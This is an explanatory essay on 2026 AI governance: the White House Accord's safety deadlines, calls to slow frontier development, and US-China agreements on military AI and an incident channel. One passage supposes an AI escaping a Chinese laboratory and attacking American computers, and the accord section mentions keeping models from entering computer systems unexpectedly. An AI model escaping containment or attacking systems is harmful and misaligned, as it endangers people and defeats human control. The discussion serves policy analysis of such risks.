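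Friendly countries can accept that risk, as Britain and the United States did during the war, although Congress cut Britain off soon afterwards. Opposed blocs would have to begin a joint project with work that each is willing to share. Tests for dangerous behaviour are a good candidate, because a country that learns to recognise an unsafe model becomes safer without becoming much more powerful. Building superintelligence in a shared laboratory would require more trust than agreeing not to build it.

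### The calls to pace development, and the White House Accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published a statement on pacing the frontier. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, soon supported him. Critics replied that government intervention could mostly protect the companies that are already ahead.

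That suspicion is reasonable, since the leader gains most if every competitor keeps its current place. But a company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to delay its own training, as Anthropic did at the end of November.

The White House Accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026, is the nearest thing to a common rule in the United States. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House announced afterwards. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum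 standards for these controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

These are useful precautions, and a deadline is easier to check than a general promise. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan concluded that the accord does not slow the race. The auditors could make a later agreement on speed easier to enforce, but only if they told the government or the other signatories how capable each company's unreleased models were.

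### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI at the time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

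After the September summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the channel was still not working in mid-November and that the two governments relied on direct contact between senior officials.

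Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the broadcaster CNBC two versions of their understanding on military AI. The first was that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and the second was that no "major military operation" should go ahead without a person involved. The second is much narrower, because most military decisions are not about major operations. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them.

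The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

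| | In writing | Only in spoken accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **September 2026** | US fact sheet: a dialogue and an incident channel | |
| **November 2026** | Chinese reports: AI should remain under human control | Bessent: a person involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. It might allow one officer to approve a whole campaign in advance, or it might require a commander to confirm every strike. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding covers more, but it is no easier to check, because satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target.

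Both sides also said what they would not accept. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reports. Bessent ruled out giving up the American lead. China objected to AI alliances that exclude it. Its published reports did not repeat the military pledge in Bessent's terms.

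The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, a quick and believable explanation might stop the United States from treating it as an act of war. The channel would matter more if the two countries relied on threats of sabotage to restrain each other. But it would not reveal a secret project, and its usefulness depends on governments admitting to embarrassing accidents. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. Shared tests would do more for a future agreement to slow down, because the two governments cannot agree on a safe pace until they have a common way to measure how dangerous a system is.

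Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That is probably why the two countries could reach it, since keeping a person involved in major military operations does not require either one to delay training its next model.
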